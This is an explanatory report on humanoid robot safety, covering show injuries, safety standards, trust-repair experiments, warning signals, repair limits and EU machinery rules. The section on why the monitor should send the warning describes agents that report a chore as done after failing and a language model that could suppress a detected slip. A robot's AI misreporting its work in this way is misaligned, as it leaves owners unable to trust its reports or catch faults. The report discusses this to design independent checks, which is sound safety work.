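The best-documented injury happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, on 12 November 2025. A robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, knocking out four teeth and leaving her needing three stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026). Local authorities added that staff had been rehearsing a show not yet open to the public, and the operating company confirmed that it had settled with the family and that the robot was a Unitree (羊城晚报,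 2026).

The museum's explanation is more credible than most because the museum blames the people running the exhibit. The explanation also shows that a clip of the kick alone could have made an operator's mistake look like a robot attacking a child.

### What the standards cover

According to Prather and Keller, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robot arms, requires typical high-risk safety functions to reach a reliability called performance level d. This means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years, of continuous operation. If a humanoid fell dangerously once in 1,000 hours, its failure rate would be more than a thousand times what this level allows.

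Prather and Keller doubt that a failure rate per hour is the right measure for balance. A humanoid can slip on a wet floor even when every component works, so its risk depends on where it walks and what it does there. They also note that most safety standards prohibit stops that create new hazards. A humanoid may have to swing its arms or take a step to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone.

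ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to the reasoning published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard was proposed because ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around. In June 2026, ISO listed the new standard as a committee draft under review, and it still has to go through a wider vote before publication. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

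| Document | Status | Robots it covers | What it asks about stops and falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Industrial arms | Reliable stops, but nothing specific to robots that balance |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published; revision pending | Personal care robots | Designers must minimise overturning and falling caused by failure or foreseeable misuse |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Requirements not yet final |
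| IEEE study group report | Recommendations only | Humanoids | Sets no rules for robots; calls for stability metrics, test methods and new standards that cover falls and fault handling |

ISO's public summary of the 25785-1 draft describes which robots the draft covers, but not how they must respond to a lost link or what status signals they must give. The IEEE group recommends that humanoids communicate their intentions and general state to people nearby, but manufacturers don't have to follow its report.

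ISO 25785-1 would not have applied to the robots in Beijing, Taipei or Shaanxi even if it had been finished, because the draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, which may include some show robots.

Home humanoids are also outside its scope, and ISO refers their makers to standards such as ISO 13482. ISO 13482 relies on stability tests designed for wheelchairs, which don't balance themselves or take steps. A revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), was still unpublished in April 2026. ISO is also preparing common safety requirements for service and industrial robots, but that document was still a working draft in June.

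The manager of a Chinese amusement park that puts on robot shows told 中国新闻周刊 that the industry has no uniform standard and that operators don't know what would count as compliance. His park bans large, fast movements when robots interact with children, and clears the crowd before any big move. Zhou Di, an engineer interviewed by Yicai, wants hard barriers for any show with kicks or arm swings, limits on the robots' force and range of movement, and an emergency stop close at hand.

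Beijing's economic development zone has begun a pilot scheme in which officials approve commercial robot shows and supervise them throughout. According to Yicai, the scheme provides for safety officers on site and, at fixed venues, an electronic fence that keeps the robot inside its performance area. Such a fence would have helped in Chengdu in February 2026, when a robot left its planned path and knocked over an elderly spectator, but it would not have protected the boy in Linyi, who climbed over the tape towards the robot.

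## Signals that tell people a robot has failed

The audience at Computex saw a robot collapse but couldn't tell what it meant. At home, a monitor may detect that a glass has slipped while the person in the next room sees and hears nothing. The robot needs a signal that reaches her and that she can act on.

A good signal makes people rely on a robot less when it is failing and no less when it is working. Suppose an owner checks the shelf on 10% of evenings, whether or not the robot has misplaced a glass. With a good warning light, she might check on 80% of the evenings when a glass is misplaced and still on only 10% of the others. If she checks on 80% of evenings in both cases, the light has only made her anxious. If she checks on just 5% in both cases, it has made the household less safe. No real monitor will be perfect, because false alarms will make her check on some evenings when no glass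 is misplaced.

### Restoring trust and correcting it

Many experiments judge a robot's response to a failure by how much trust it restores, which is a different goal from helping people predict how well the robot will work. Suppose a home robot drops a spoon. If this was a chance slip, the robot will still put away 95 of every 100 glasses safely. If a worn tendon caused the drop, it will put away only 70 safely. The owner doesn't know why the robot dropped the spoon, so she will expect the same performance in both cases unless the robot gives her information about the cause.

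| | Chance slip | Worn tendon |
|---|---|---|
| Safe placements per 100 glasses | 95 | 70 |
| What she expects if the robot stays silent | 80 | 80 |
| What she expects if it apologises | 90 | 90 |
| What she expects if it tests its grip and reports the result | 93 | 72 |

The apology makes her estimate more accurate if the drop was a chance slip and less accurate if a worn tendon caused it. If worn tendons cause three of every four drops, the apology raises her average error from about 11 points to 16. With the grip test, her average error is 2 points. The apology restores trust but worsens calibration, because the robot would apologise in the same way whatever had caused the drop.

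*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (De Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) uses "repair" for raising trust that is too low and "dampening" for lowering trust that is too high. *Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) turns this into a rule that a robot should dampen trust when a person overestimates its reliability and repair trust when the person underestimates it. The rule is sensible but hard to follow, because the robot would need accurate information about both its own reliability and the person's estimate of it.

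A robot can also reduce how much trust a job requires. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) suggests giving people more control when a robot's abilities no longer match the task. The paper is about search and rescue teams, but a home robot whose grip may be unreliable could similarly stop handling glasses and keep carrying napkins.

### Robots that admit their mistakes

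In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot, taking turns to place flat pieces inside a printed outline. They programmed the robot to fail in three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or didn't fully close its gripper and carried on as though it had picked the piece up. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and the other 36 saw all three kinds.

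The robot reacted differently to each of three failures. After one, it carried on without comment. After another, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong, and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing. After the third, it explained exactly what had happened, apologised, and corrected the error if it had misplaced a piece or missed a grasp.

Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed on a seven-point scale. The average fell from 6.66 before any failure to 5.69 after the first. When the robot had missed a grasp or misplaced a piece, people rated it higher if it acknowledged the failure, and a vague apology raised ratings about as much as the full explanation and correction. After a freeze, acknowledgement made no reliable difference. Seeing different kinds of failure made the robot seem less intelligent than seeing the same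 one repeatedly, but only after the second failure. The variety of failures had no reliable effect on trust.

Higher ratings may partly reflect better judgement. A robot that notices a missed grasp and tries again is more useful than one that doesn't, and if it usually reports its errors, people have more reason to believe a task went well when it reports none. But people also trusted the robot more after the vague apology, which left the mistake in place. Tabatabaei and colleagues did not measure whether people then inspected the robot's next piece more closely. The robot also never apologised for a piece it had placed correctly, so the experiment can't show how false alarms would affect reliance.

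The participants' comments are better evidence that a signal helps. One person said the misplaced triangle made them think they were analysing the puzzle wrongly. Another didn't know whether to help when the robot stayed silent. A signal could have shown both of them where the problem was, regardless of how it affected their trust.

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested a robot that apologised for its failures without correcting them. Thirty students worked with a four-legged robot with an arm and a small screen for a face. The robot delivered foam bricks for a wall and counted the bricks left in storage, succeeding once and failing once at each task. After each failure, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The table shows average trust out of 100.

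| | Delivering bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |

After the apology, participants regained 44% of the lost trust in the first task and 38% in the second, although the robot had not become any more capable. The apology for the dropped spoon had a similar effect. Participants partly separated manners from skill, since their ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered more than their ratings of its competence. The study had no group that saw the failure without an apology, so some of the recovery may have come from time passing.

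Naderi and colleagues also asked participants whether they would give the robot another chance at a similar task. The share who agreed was 90% after one failure and 63% after two. This question comes closer to measuring reliance than a trust questionnaire does, but everyone had already heard the apology, so the answers don't show what effect the apology had.

Apologies and similar strategies don't restore trust consistently. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) cites a literature review that found mixed results, and *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) proposes a model to explain them. Promises are especially risky. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment in which trust fell further when a robot promised to do better and then failed again than when it gave no response.

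A robot's manner can affect trust even without a staged failure. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran a pilot in which 29 people solved a mystery with Misty-II, a small social robot that worked without a hidden operator. One version of the robot encouraged people and responded to signs of frustration, while the other gave little beyond direct answers. In the main analysis of 24 people, trust on one scale averaged 67 out of 100 for the encouraging version and 39 for the plainer one. Task accuracy was 66% with the encouraging version and 60% with the plainer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

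Some of that extra trust may have been deserved, because the encouraging robot gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges and the plainer one in 68%. The pilot is small, and when Heron and Lau included all 29 people, the estimated effect on trust roughly halved and became uncertain. Like the study with the expressive Pepper, the pilot is a reason not to judge whether a robot is working by its pleasant manner.

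### Failures that look like competence

People most need a signal when a robot does the wrong thing smoothly. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, they bet $2 of their payment on either the robot or a coin flip. The researchers combined each choice with the person's confidence into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

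| What the robot did in the first video | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle instead of grasping it | −3.40 |
| Lapse: reached for the bottle, then froze | −2.46 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The bottle stayed out of the trash in all five cases, but people lost much more confidence after a clumsy failure than after most of the smooth ones. The evidence for a difference between failure types is fairly weak after correcting for multiple tests. Of those who saw the thermos go into the trash, 42% thought the robot had succeeded. Anyone who had bet on the robot also lost $2, which should have been a sign that something was wrong, yet average confidence did not fall.

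Confidence also came back quickly. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence. The bet was reasonable, since even those who had seen a failure had now seen two successes in three attempts, but that is much too little evidence for leaving a robot alone with wine glasses.

This experiment comes closest to testing reliance because people risked money. But the robot gave no warnings, so the study shows which failures people overlook, not which signals would help. The researchers didn't tell participants that a person was controlling the arm remotely, as also happens in some public demonstrations. In a home, the glass on the edge of the shelf is more like the thermos than the pushed bottle, because the arm completes its movement and the hand comes away empty.

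### Showing the failure through movement

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) describes a way for a robot to show what it is trying to do and why it can't. Earlier robots repeated the failed action. If a cup is too heavy, a robot that keeps reaching for it and backing away may seem to have a software fault. In the new method, the hand stays on the cup while the rest of the arm moves as the hand would have moved if the robot could lift it, so the elbow rises and the robot appears to strain.

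A program finds this movement by minimising

c(ξ) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

where ξ is the series of arm positions, and c(ξ) is lower the more the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the hand's intended path. The second term penalises jerky movement, and λ sets how much that matters. The hand must stay where it got stuck, and the robot must not collide with anything. It makes the attempt quickly, returns more slowly, and does this three times.

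In an online test with 120 people and a simulated robot, 95% of those who saw the robot's straining movements picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failure. They were also better at identifying the cause of the failure. People rated the straining robot as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it, but this doesn't show that they would rely on it correctly.

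Kwon and colleagues point out that their method can't express failures of grasping or perception, so it would not help with a glass that is slipping or standing over the edge of a shelf. The method also works only if the robot can detect that it is stuck. Their work shows that a signal can help people understand why a robot failed, as well as that it failed, at least if they are watching.

### Comparing the channels

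None of these experiments compared different ways of sending a warning in a home, so the comparison below rests on how each channel works.

| Channel | Who perceives it | How fast | What can remain if the main computer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Anyone who can see it and knows the colours | At once, if they are looking | A warning colour from a separate controller |
| Tone | Most people nearby, even in the next room, unless they are deaf or the room is noisy | About a second | A buzzer with its own battery |
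| Speech | People close enough to make out the words and who know the language | Several seconds | At most a recorded sentence |
| Posture, such as kneeling | People who can see the robot | A few seconds | Nothing reliable, since the robot may fall |
| Movement that shows the problem | People who watch until it ends | Several seconds | Nothing |
| Phone message | The owner anywhere, but not a visitor or a small child | Seconds to hours | An alert from the maker's server that the robot has gone offline |

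No single channel is enough for the kitchen accident, because the person in the next room won't see a light and can't tell from a tone which shelf to check. A sensible combination is a short tone to get her attention, a spoken instruction, and a light that stays on for anyone who comes in later. A phone message can give the details and serve as a record. For noisy construction sites, Naderi and colleagues recommend relying more on visual signals than on voice.

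A failure light must have only one meaning, so indicators that also signal other things, such as NEO's rings, would be poorly suited to warning of failure unless the colour or pattern were unmistakable. Webb and Hunt recommend teaching people where a robot may fail before a mission begins. A household could likewise see and hear each warning before the robot does its first chore.

A crash of the main computer could disable all of a robot's failure signals at once. In Heron and Lau's pilot, a single dialogue program on an external computer controlled Misty's speech, face, lights and movement. A home humanoid could instead have a small separate controller that receives a regular "heartbeat" signal from the main computer and turns on a warning light and buzzer if the signal stops. The robot also needs a visible sign that it is working normally, since an unlit warning light could mean either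 that all is well or that the light has lost power.

Speech is less dependable when the robot needs an answer. In five of Heron and Lau's 29 sessions, speech recognition failed in more than 60% of exchanges. In the other sessions, communication broke down in nearly a quarter of exchanges. A person may understand the robot's spoken warning even when it can't understand her reply, so she should be able to answer with a button or on her phone. The robot should stay stopped until she does.

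### Why a face is not enough

A human-like face has limits as a failure signal because people can see it only from the front and read it as emotion. A sad face could mean that the robot has dropped something, that its battery is low or that it is responding to a sad story. In Naderi and colleagues' study, the sad face and apology mainly made the robot seem more friendly and communicative. If a crash freezes the robot's screen on a smile, the robot will still look content after it has stopped working.

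A face can still help by drawing attention to a clearer signal. That signal should also match the robot. Some participants in Naderi and colleagues' study found human speech odd coming from a dog-like robot and would have preferred a short tone.

### Why the monitor should send the warning

A monitor that reads the touch sensors or compares camera images with a prediction should switch on the light and tone directly, without relying on the speech model. The monitor has more direct evidence of a failure. The speech model may have no information about the grip, and even an agent that has images can still report success after failing. The monitor should also pass the speech system a fixed record of the object, the place, the time and what the sensors detected.

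A template can turn that record into a sentence. A language model could translate the sentence or answer questions about it, but it should not be able to suppress the warning or report the chore as complete while the warning is active. Otherwise, an error in the language model could hide a slip that the robot had detected.

The monitor can fail silently too, so the robot should test it regularly and treat a failed test as an error state in its own right.

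### Wording the message

A useful message states what failed, what is uncertain, what the robot has stopped doing and what the person should do now. For the glass on the shelf, the wording might be:

| Part of the message | Wording |
|---|---|
| What to do now | "Please check the wine glass on the cupboard shelf." |
| What failed | "It slipped in the robot's right hand." |
| What is uncertain | "The cameras can't see whether its base is fully on the shelf." |
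| What the robot has stopped doing | "The robot has stopped handling glass." |

The instruction comes first because speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, the whole message takes about 13 seconds, but the listener knows what to do in less than four. A vague apology like the one in the tangram study may be acceptable for a puzzle with seven pieces on a table, but here it would leave her to search the whole kitchen.

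The message doesn't mention the worn tendon because the sensors detected a slip, and the tendon is only one possible cause until someone tests the hand. The message also includes no promise that the next glass will be safe. The robot can end with an apology if the household likes one, as long as the apology doesn't replace or delay the rest.

The wording should depend on what failed and when the robot detects it. If the grip monitor detects a glass slipping early enough for the robot to set it down, the message could be, "A glass slipped and is now on the counter. The robot has stopped handling glass. Please put the other glasses away yourself." Speech is too slow to save a glass that is still turning in the hand, so the robot has to act first and explain afterwards. If the monitor has failed, the robot should report, "The robot can't check its grip. It has stopped handling glass."

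### Too many warnings

People may stop responding to a robot that warns them too often. Suppose it puts away 300 glasses a month and misplaces three. A monitor that catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successes will send about 17 warnings, of which two or three are real. After several pointless trips to the kitchen, the owner may start ignoring all of them. Unlike the delay from restarting a chore, the harm from false alarms grows with time, because each one makes the next real warning easier to dismiss.

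Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. If the monitor caught 60% of failures with false alarms in 1% of successes, the owner would get about five warnings a month, and more than one in three would be real. It may be better to vary the signal with the possible harm. The robot should sound a tone at once for a glass above a toddler's play area, but it could add a doubtful placement at the back of a high shelf to a list on the owner's phone. The experiments described here were too short to test alarm fatigue, which would take weeks in real homes.

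Participants preferred robots that acknowledged a missed grasp or showed why they were stuck. For failures that people can see, this is fairly reassuring to makers who may worry that a robot that keeps announcing its failures will put customers off. A short freeze may not need an announcement. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that pointing it out reduced trust, but the differences could be due to chance.

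When a failure is hidden, however, a correct warning will probably lower trust in the robot, for example if the person thinks the thermos was the right object. A competitor's robot that gives no warning may then look better. The warning is supposed to lower trust in this case, but a company that judges its warnings only by customer satisfaction would have a reason to remove the ones that work.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

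A message such as "95% sure the glass is safe" can be worse than no number if only 80% of the glasses that get this estimate are safe. The manufacturer can check the estimate by inspecting several hundred placements that received it. As with an alarm threshold, the manufacturer would have to repeat the check whenever conditions change.

It is safer to tell the owner what the sensors could and couldn't detect. A statement like "The cameras can't see the base" remains true even if the robot's estimate of the risk is badly wrong. For tasks that gather information, Naderi and colleagues recommend photos, confidence scores and time stamps that workers can check. A photo of the shelf would let the owner judge the risk herself, although the edge of the glass may be too small or well hidden to show.

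The same care applies when there is no warning. In the example with 17 warnings, about one in 470 of the glasses that triggered no warning would still be badly placed, compared with one in 100 without a monitor. Because some risk remains, the robot's app should read "No problem detected" rather than "All glasses safe".

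## Setting out who may repair what

A message about a wine glass on the edge of a shelf helps only if somebody can fix the problem and knows they are allowed to. The robot, a person nearby, a remote operator and a technician can each see, fix and check different things.

| Repairer | What they can see | What they can do | What they can verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | Its joint readings, touch sensors and camera images | Tighten its grip, put things down, try again, stop | That its hand is empty, and perhaps that its grip holds under load |
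| A person nearby | The shelf, the glass and the robot's outside | Move objects, keep others away, press stop | That the glass is safe |
| A remote operator | Camera views, and any data the robot sends | Move the arms, end the chore | Whatever the cameras show |
| A technician or the maker | The inside of the hand, test equipment, service records | Replace parts, recalibrate, change the software | That the hand works again |

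The robot is the quickest of the four but the least independent, because it has to check its hand with sensors that may be part of the problem. If a touch sensor missed the slip, its later normal readings are weak evidence that the grip is sound. The technician is more independent, but a hand can pass every test on a workbench and still fail with a wet glass in this kitchen.

### Helping a robot like a colleague

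People often start helping a robot before anyone has decided whose job it is. In the study *Helping or watching it happen*, 17 people each played eight games of tic-tac-toe against Epi, a humanoid that marks its squares by placing balls on a grid. The players learned only afterwards that a hidden operator had chosen Epi's movements from a set of recordings. Epi had no sensors in its hands. When it missed a ball, it still moved its empty hand to the grid and opened it.

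The researchers analysed 26 short clips, mostly of unplanned mistakes like this one. One player rolled a dropped ball under Epi's moving hand towards the square the hand was heading for. Another was visibly uneasy about reaching into Epi's side of the table, but tugged the ball out from under its hand and put it in place. Some players straightened balls after the match was over. One woman left Epi's ball alone and blocked the line that Epi would have been building if its hand had held a ball.

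The researchers conclude that the players kept the game going and helped produce Epi's apparent competence. This is a plausible reading of the clips, but the researchers selected them and describe the study as a source of hypotheses. They did not test whether an onlooker would rate Epi as more capable after seeing it receive help. No one played against a machine without a human shape, and people may well tidy up after such machines too. The players' manners do suggest that they saw Epi as more than a tool. Several waited for its hand to withdraw before they reached in, and one asked, "should I help him?"

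The player put that question to a researcher behind a curtain, whose job included repositioning balls that Epi had missed. At Epi's first miss, both of them had reached out, and the player had stopped when she saw the researcher's hand. At the next miss she waited. In a home with a remote operator, the owner could similarly leave a badly placed glass alone because she assumes the operator is dealing with it.

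Help can also hide a fault. Suppose a worn tendon makes the robot misplace 30 of every 100 glasses, and the owner's husband pushes 24 of them back without mentioning it. The owner then finds 94 of the 100 glasses standing safely in the cupboard. With a new tendon the figure would be 95, so she has almost no way to tell that anything is wrong. A simple remedy is a button or spoken command that records "I moved this", so that each correction counts as a robot failure.

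Catching a falling humanoid by the arm, as people naturally do with a stumbling colleague, is dangerous because the robot may weigh as much as a person and its legs may still be kicking. Nobody should try to catch it, and people at home should move objects only when the robot is standing still with its hands withdrawn.

### What people want the robot to fix by itself

Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied what a robot should do when it can't carry out a request as given. By "repair" they mean an alternative that the robot chooses itself. For example, someone asks the robot to put the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another household member has told it not to use the counter, so it puts them on the table. In an online study, 162 people each read four versions of one of six such stories.

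| What the robot did | Called its action appropriate | Called the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and gave no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Chose an alternative and named the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Chose an alternative and gave the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Chose an alternative and gave the reasons for the conflict and for its choice | 76.5% | 93.2% |

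People clearly preferred the robot to try something rather than do nothing. But in no version did the robot choose an alternative without saying so, so the online study can't show how much of that preference was for the repair and how much was for the explanation. The alternative was apparently the same in the last three versions, yet approval rose by 29 percentage points as the explanation improved. Some of that increase is reasonable, because a reader who knows about the wet paint on the counter can see why the table was a better choice. But a fluent explanation could also raise approval of a bad choice.

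Approval also depended on what could go wrong. In one story the robot couldn't walk the dogs, so it opened the back door and let them out. When the story included a repair, 65% of responses called this inappropriate, compared with 11% for the grocery story.

Lee and colleagues then interviewed 24 people who had gone through further stories with a real robot in the room, eight for each kind of risk. Of the eight who considered risks to safety, five wanted the robot to stop and tell someone rather than attempt any repair itself. Where the risk was extra work, six of the eight wanted the robot to weigh the consequences before acting. Participants accepted toys sorted into the wrong boxes, but not groceries spilled at a door the robot could not manage. Where the risk was to privacy, half wanted the robot to act alone within limits they had set beforehand.

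These are opinions about imagined events, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, and eight people per risk is very few. The opinions still support the idea that a robot with an unreliable grip should stop handling glasses, though it could put the napkins away with its other hand without asking. In these stories the robot always detected the problem, but a robot at home may not.

### When the symptom goes and the cause stays

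Once someone has pushed the glass back, nothing in the kitchen looks wrong, but the tendon in the robot's hand is still worn. This partial repair can be worse than leaving the mess visible, because it removes the only reason anyone had to look for a cause. The robot should therefore record the glass and the hand as separate problems, and moving the glass should close only the first.

A restart is another common partial repair. It can fix a program that has stopped responding but not a damaged tendon, and it may erase the grip readings that would have shown which finger slipped. The robot should save those readings before it shuts down.

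The household could test the hand after the restart by checking whether the robot can safely put away nine wet plastic tumblers in a row. If a hand with a worn tendon places 70 in 100 safely, it would pass only about 4% of the time (0.7^9). But a hand with a new tendon that places 95 in 100 safely would fail 37% of the time. Measuring how much force each finger can hold before it slips would probably separate good tendons from worn ones much faster than counting successes.

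Replacing a worn part, such as a tendon, can introduce a new error if nobody recalibrates the robot. If a new shoulder joint sits one degree away from where the software expects it, a hand 60 cm from the shoulder will be about 1 cm off. Epi's researchers had to line up the table with its body by hand, and when the alignment was slightly wrong, Epi missed the ball but still completed the gesture. A robot with cameras and touch sensors can correct some of this, but π0's performance on LIBERO-Plus collapsed when the arm started in a different pose, so it isn't safe to assume that a policy will adapt.

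NEO may need less manual recalibration. The repair website iFixit lists its accuracy as 1 mm and its calibration method as continuous AI-based adaptation. This adaptation could correct a small offset after a repair, but it could also make wear harder to notice. If the software pulls harder on a tendon as it weakens, the grip could look normal until the robot can pull no harder. A robot that adapts in this way should report how much it is compensating.

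A new part can restrict how the rest of the robot moves. Unitree's *G1-Flagship Version C End INSPIRE Dexterous Hand Disassembly and Assembly Guide Manual* tells users not to make the robot squat or lie down once the hand is fitted, because either movement could damage the hand. This is a serious loss for a robot whose safest way to stop is to lower itself to the floor. Whoever fits the hand needs to check both that the fingers move and which safe states the robot still has.

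Software updates change a robot's behaviour without leaving a visible trace. Suppose a robot handles 90 plates and 10 glasses, each with 90% success. An update raises its success with plates to 96% and lowers it with glasses to 70%. Its overall rate rises from 90% to 93.4%, so the maker could truthfully announce an improvement even though the owner's glasses are now three times as likely to end up badly placed. The owner's experience from before the update no longer predicts the robot's performance well. She should watch it do its riskiest chores again before leaving it alone with them, and the maker should give results for each type of object.

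### What makers allow

Makers differ on how much users may take apart. Unitree publishes a guide so that users can remove and refit the hand on its G1 humanoid. Unitree's *Warranty* for its Z1 robot arm ends coverage if anyone opens the shell, disassembles the arm or modifies it without permission. In its manual for the G2, a wheeled humanoid, the Chinese company AGIBOT forbids users to disassemble the robot and allows only accessories it has specified.

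Makers should state separately which repairs void the warranty and which are prohibited for safety reasons. An owner who reads only that opening the shell will void her warranty doesn't learn whether it could injure her, and she might reasonably decide to open it once the warranty has run out.

AGIBOT gives the clearest rule on when a fault means the robot should no longer be used. If the robot malfunctions, the user must stop it immediately and call a professional technician. The user must also press the emergency stop before any maintenance and switch off the power before working on the circuits. That order suits a wheeled robot, but a two-legged one needs support first. The contents page of Unitree's G1 manual lists a check before power-on and procedures for starting the robot while it is sitting or hanging.

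Taken literally, AGIBOT's rule would also require owners to call a technician whenever the robot drops a spoon. Few owners would do that for long, and once they get used to ignoring the rule, they may ignore it when they do need a technician.

The wait for a repair adds to the temptation to carry on. Unitree promises a repaired or replacement part for the Z1 within 20 days of receiving the broken one. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), which cover a four-legged robot, let the company choose between repair and replacement. If it does neither within 30 days, either side may end the lease. 1X advertises a one-day service replacement for NEO's tendon drives, but its *Pre-Order Terms* leave the details of the warranty to the order invitation or the terms of sale. The one-day figure is a specification, so a buyer would need to check whether the contract includes it.

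Boston Dynamics' Spot robot can inspect equipment with a vision-language model. The company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), evidently updated since, tell customers to verify the model's output independently before making decisions based on it. When a household robot inspects its own hand, the household should likewise verify the result independently before returning the robot to service. The owner would also need to see the grip record from the evening of the slip, and a contract that settles who pays for a repair doesn't necessarily give her access to that record.

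### Allowing some work with a known defect

Airlines face the same choice between grounding a machine for every defect and letting people improvise. They settle it in advance with a minimum equipment list. The aviation authority approves this list, which names the items that may be out of order at takeoff and the conditions that then apply. A broken weather radar might be acceptable if the forecast shows no storms on the route. Most entries set a deadline for the repair, commonly three, ten or 120 days, and staff label the broken item so that the next crew knows about it. Any safety-related item that isn't on the list has to work. The captain can still refuse to fly with a defect that the list permits.

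An entry for the table-clearing robot might be:

| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Defect | One weak finger on the right hand |
| Permitted | Napkins, plastic cups, wiping the table |
| Forbidden | Glass, knives, hot food and drink |
| Notice | Amber light on the right wrist, and a restriction in the app |
| Deadline | Ten days, then no work with the right hand |

The most valuable feature to copy is the default that a defect nobody has assessed should stop the robot from doing any chore the defect could affect. Today, an owner might assume that a robot can still work because it still walks and talks.

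The comparison has limits, because airlines have trained crews and mechanics, and engineers can calculate fairly well what an aircraft loses without its radar. They can't calculate how a learned policy trained with five good fingers will behave with four, so the maker would have to test every permitted chore with the defect present. A list also doesn't help with a defect that nobody has detected.

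### When a repairer becomes the manufacturer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which sets safety rules for machinery, draws a legal line between repairing a machine and remaking it. A change is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into use.
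- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the machine. They must assess it against the safety requirements and declare, on their sole responsibility, that it complies. Repair and maintenance that do not affect its compliance do not count as such a change. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, companies and safety experts previously had to judge for themselves which changes required a new assessment.

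| Change to the robot | Likely status |
|---|---|
| A technician fits an identical tendon | Ordinary repair |
| The maker sends an update that it planned and assessed | Not a substantial modification |
| A repair firm fits heavier arms, and the robot then needs larger feet to stay stable | Substantial modification; the firm becomes the manufacturer |
| An owner does the same to her own robot, for her own use | Substantial modification, but she doesn't become the manufacturer |

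These are interpretations of the text, not official rulings. The last row is based on an exemption for non-professional users, which relieves the owner of the paperwork but does not reduce the danger.

A change can make the robot less safe without being a substantial modification. If a repair firm fits a weaker tendon, the robot may drop glasses more often but need no new guard or help with its balance. The change would then not be a substantial modification, and if the weaker grip breaches a safety requirement, it would not be an ordinary repair either. The legal test determines who has to certify the machine, so a household can't rely on it to judge whether the hand is safe to use.

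It is also unclear which home humanoids the regulation covers. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and its example is a washing machine with Wi-Fi. A maker could argue that a home humanoid with Wi-Fi is such an appliance. The counterargument is that a walking machine with two arms poses risks that nobody considered for a washing machine.

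For machines it covers, the regulation deals with several of the gaps described above. After a stop, the machine may generally restart only when someone deliberately operates a control, although machines in automatic mode may restart themselves if that creates no hazard. The design must let users test the safety functions where applicable, and the maker must supply the test procedures. The machine must show which safety-related software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention in its software. It must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years. But that log exists only to prove compliance to national authorities on request, so the regulation doesn't give the owner a right to read it.

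The regulation was originally due to apply from 14 January 2027, but a correction moved the date to 20 January 2027, according to the machine-safety consultancy IBF Solutions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirmed the new date in August 2026. Until then, the older Machinery Directive applies. In January 2026, industry bodies asked the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027, according to CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026). IBF Solutions says the request covers the duties to collect evidence of interventions and to keep the log. EUROGIP's August account doesn't mention a delay. The Commission also has to write the EU's requirements for high-risk AI into the machinery rules by August 2028, so the duties for robots with AI in their safety systems will change again.

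### A repair table for the table-clearing robot

A maker could list the repair limits for each error state on one page, in both the manual and the app. The table applies these limits to a two-legged home humanoid.

| Error state | Visible sign | Who may act | What is forbidden | Test that ends the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A glass is turning in the hand | Short tone; the robot stops walking | The robot: tighten the grip or set the glass down | Anyone reaching for the hand | The glass stands on a flat surface and the hand is empty |
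| A glass may be over the edge of a shelf | Tone, and a message that names the shelf | A person nearby | The robot reaching for the glass again | A person sees the whole base on the shelf; the entry for the hand stays open |
| A tendon may be worn | Amber light on the wrist | A technician; the robot may do permitted chores | Glass, knives, hot food and drink | Each finger holds a set force for as long as the walk to the cupboard takes |
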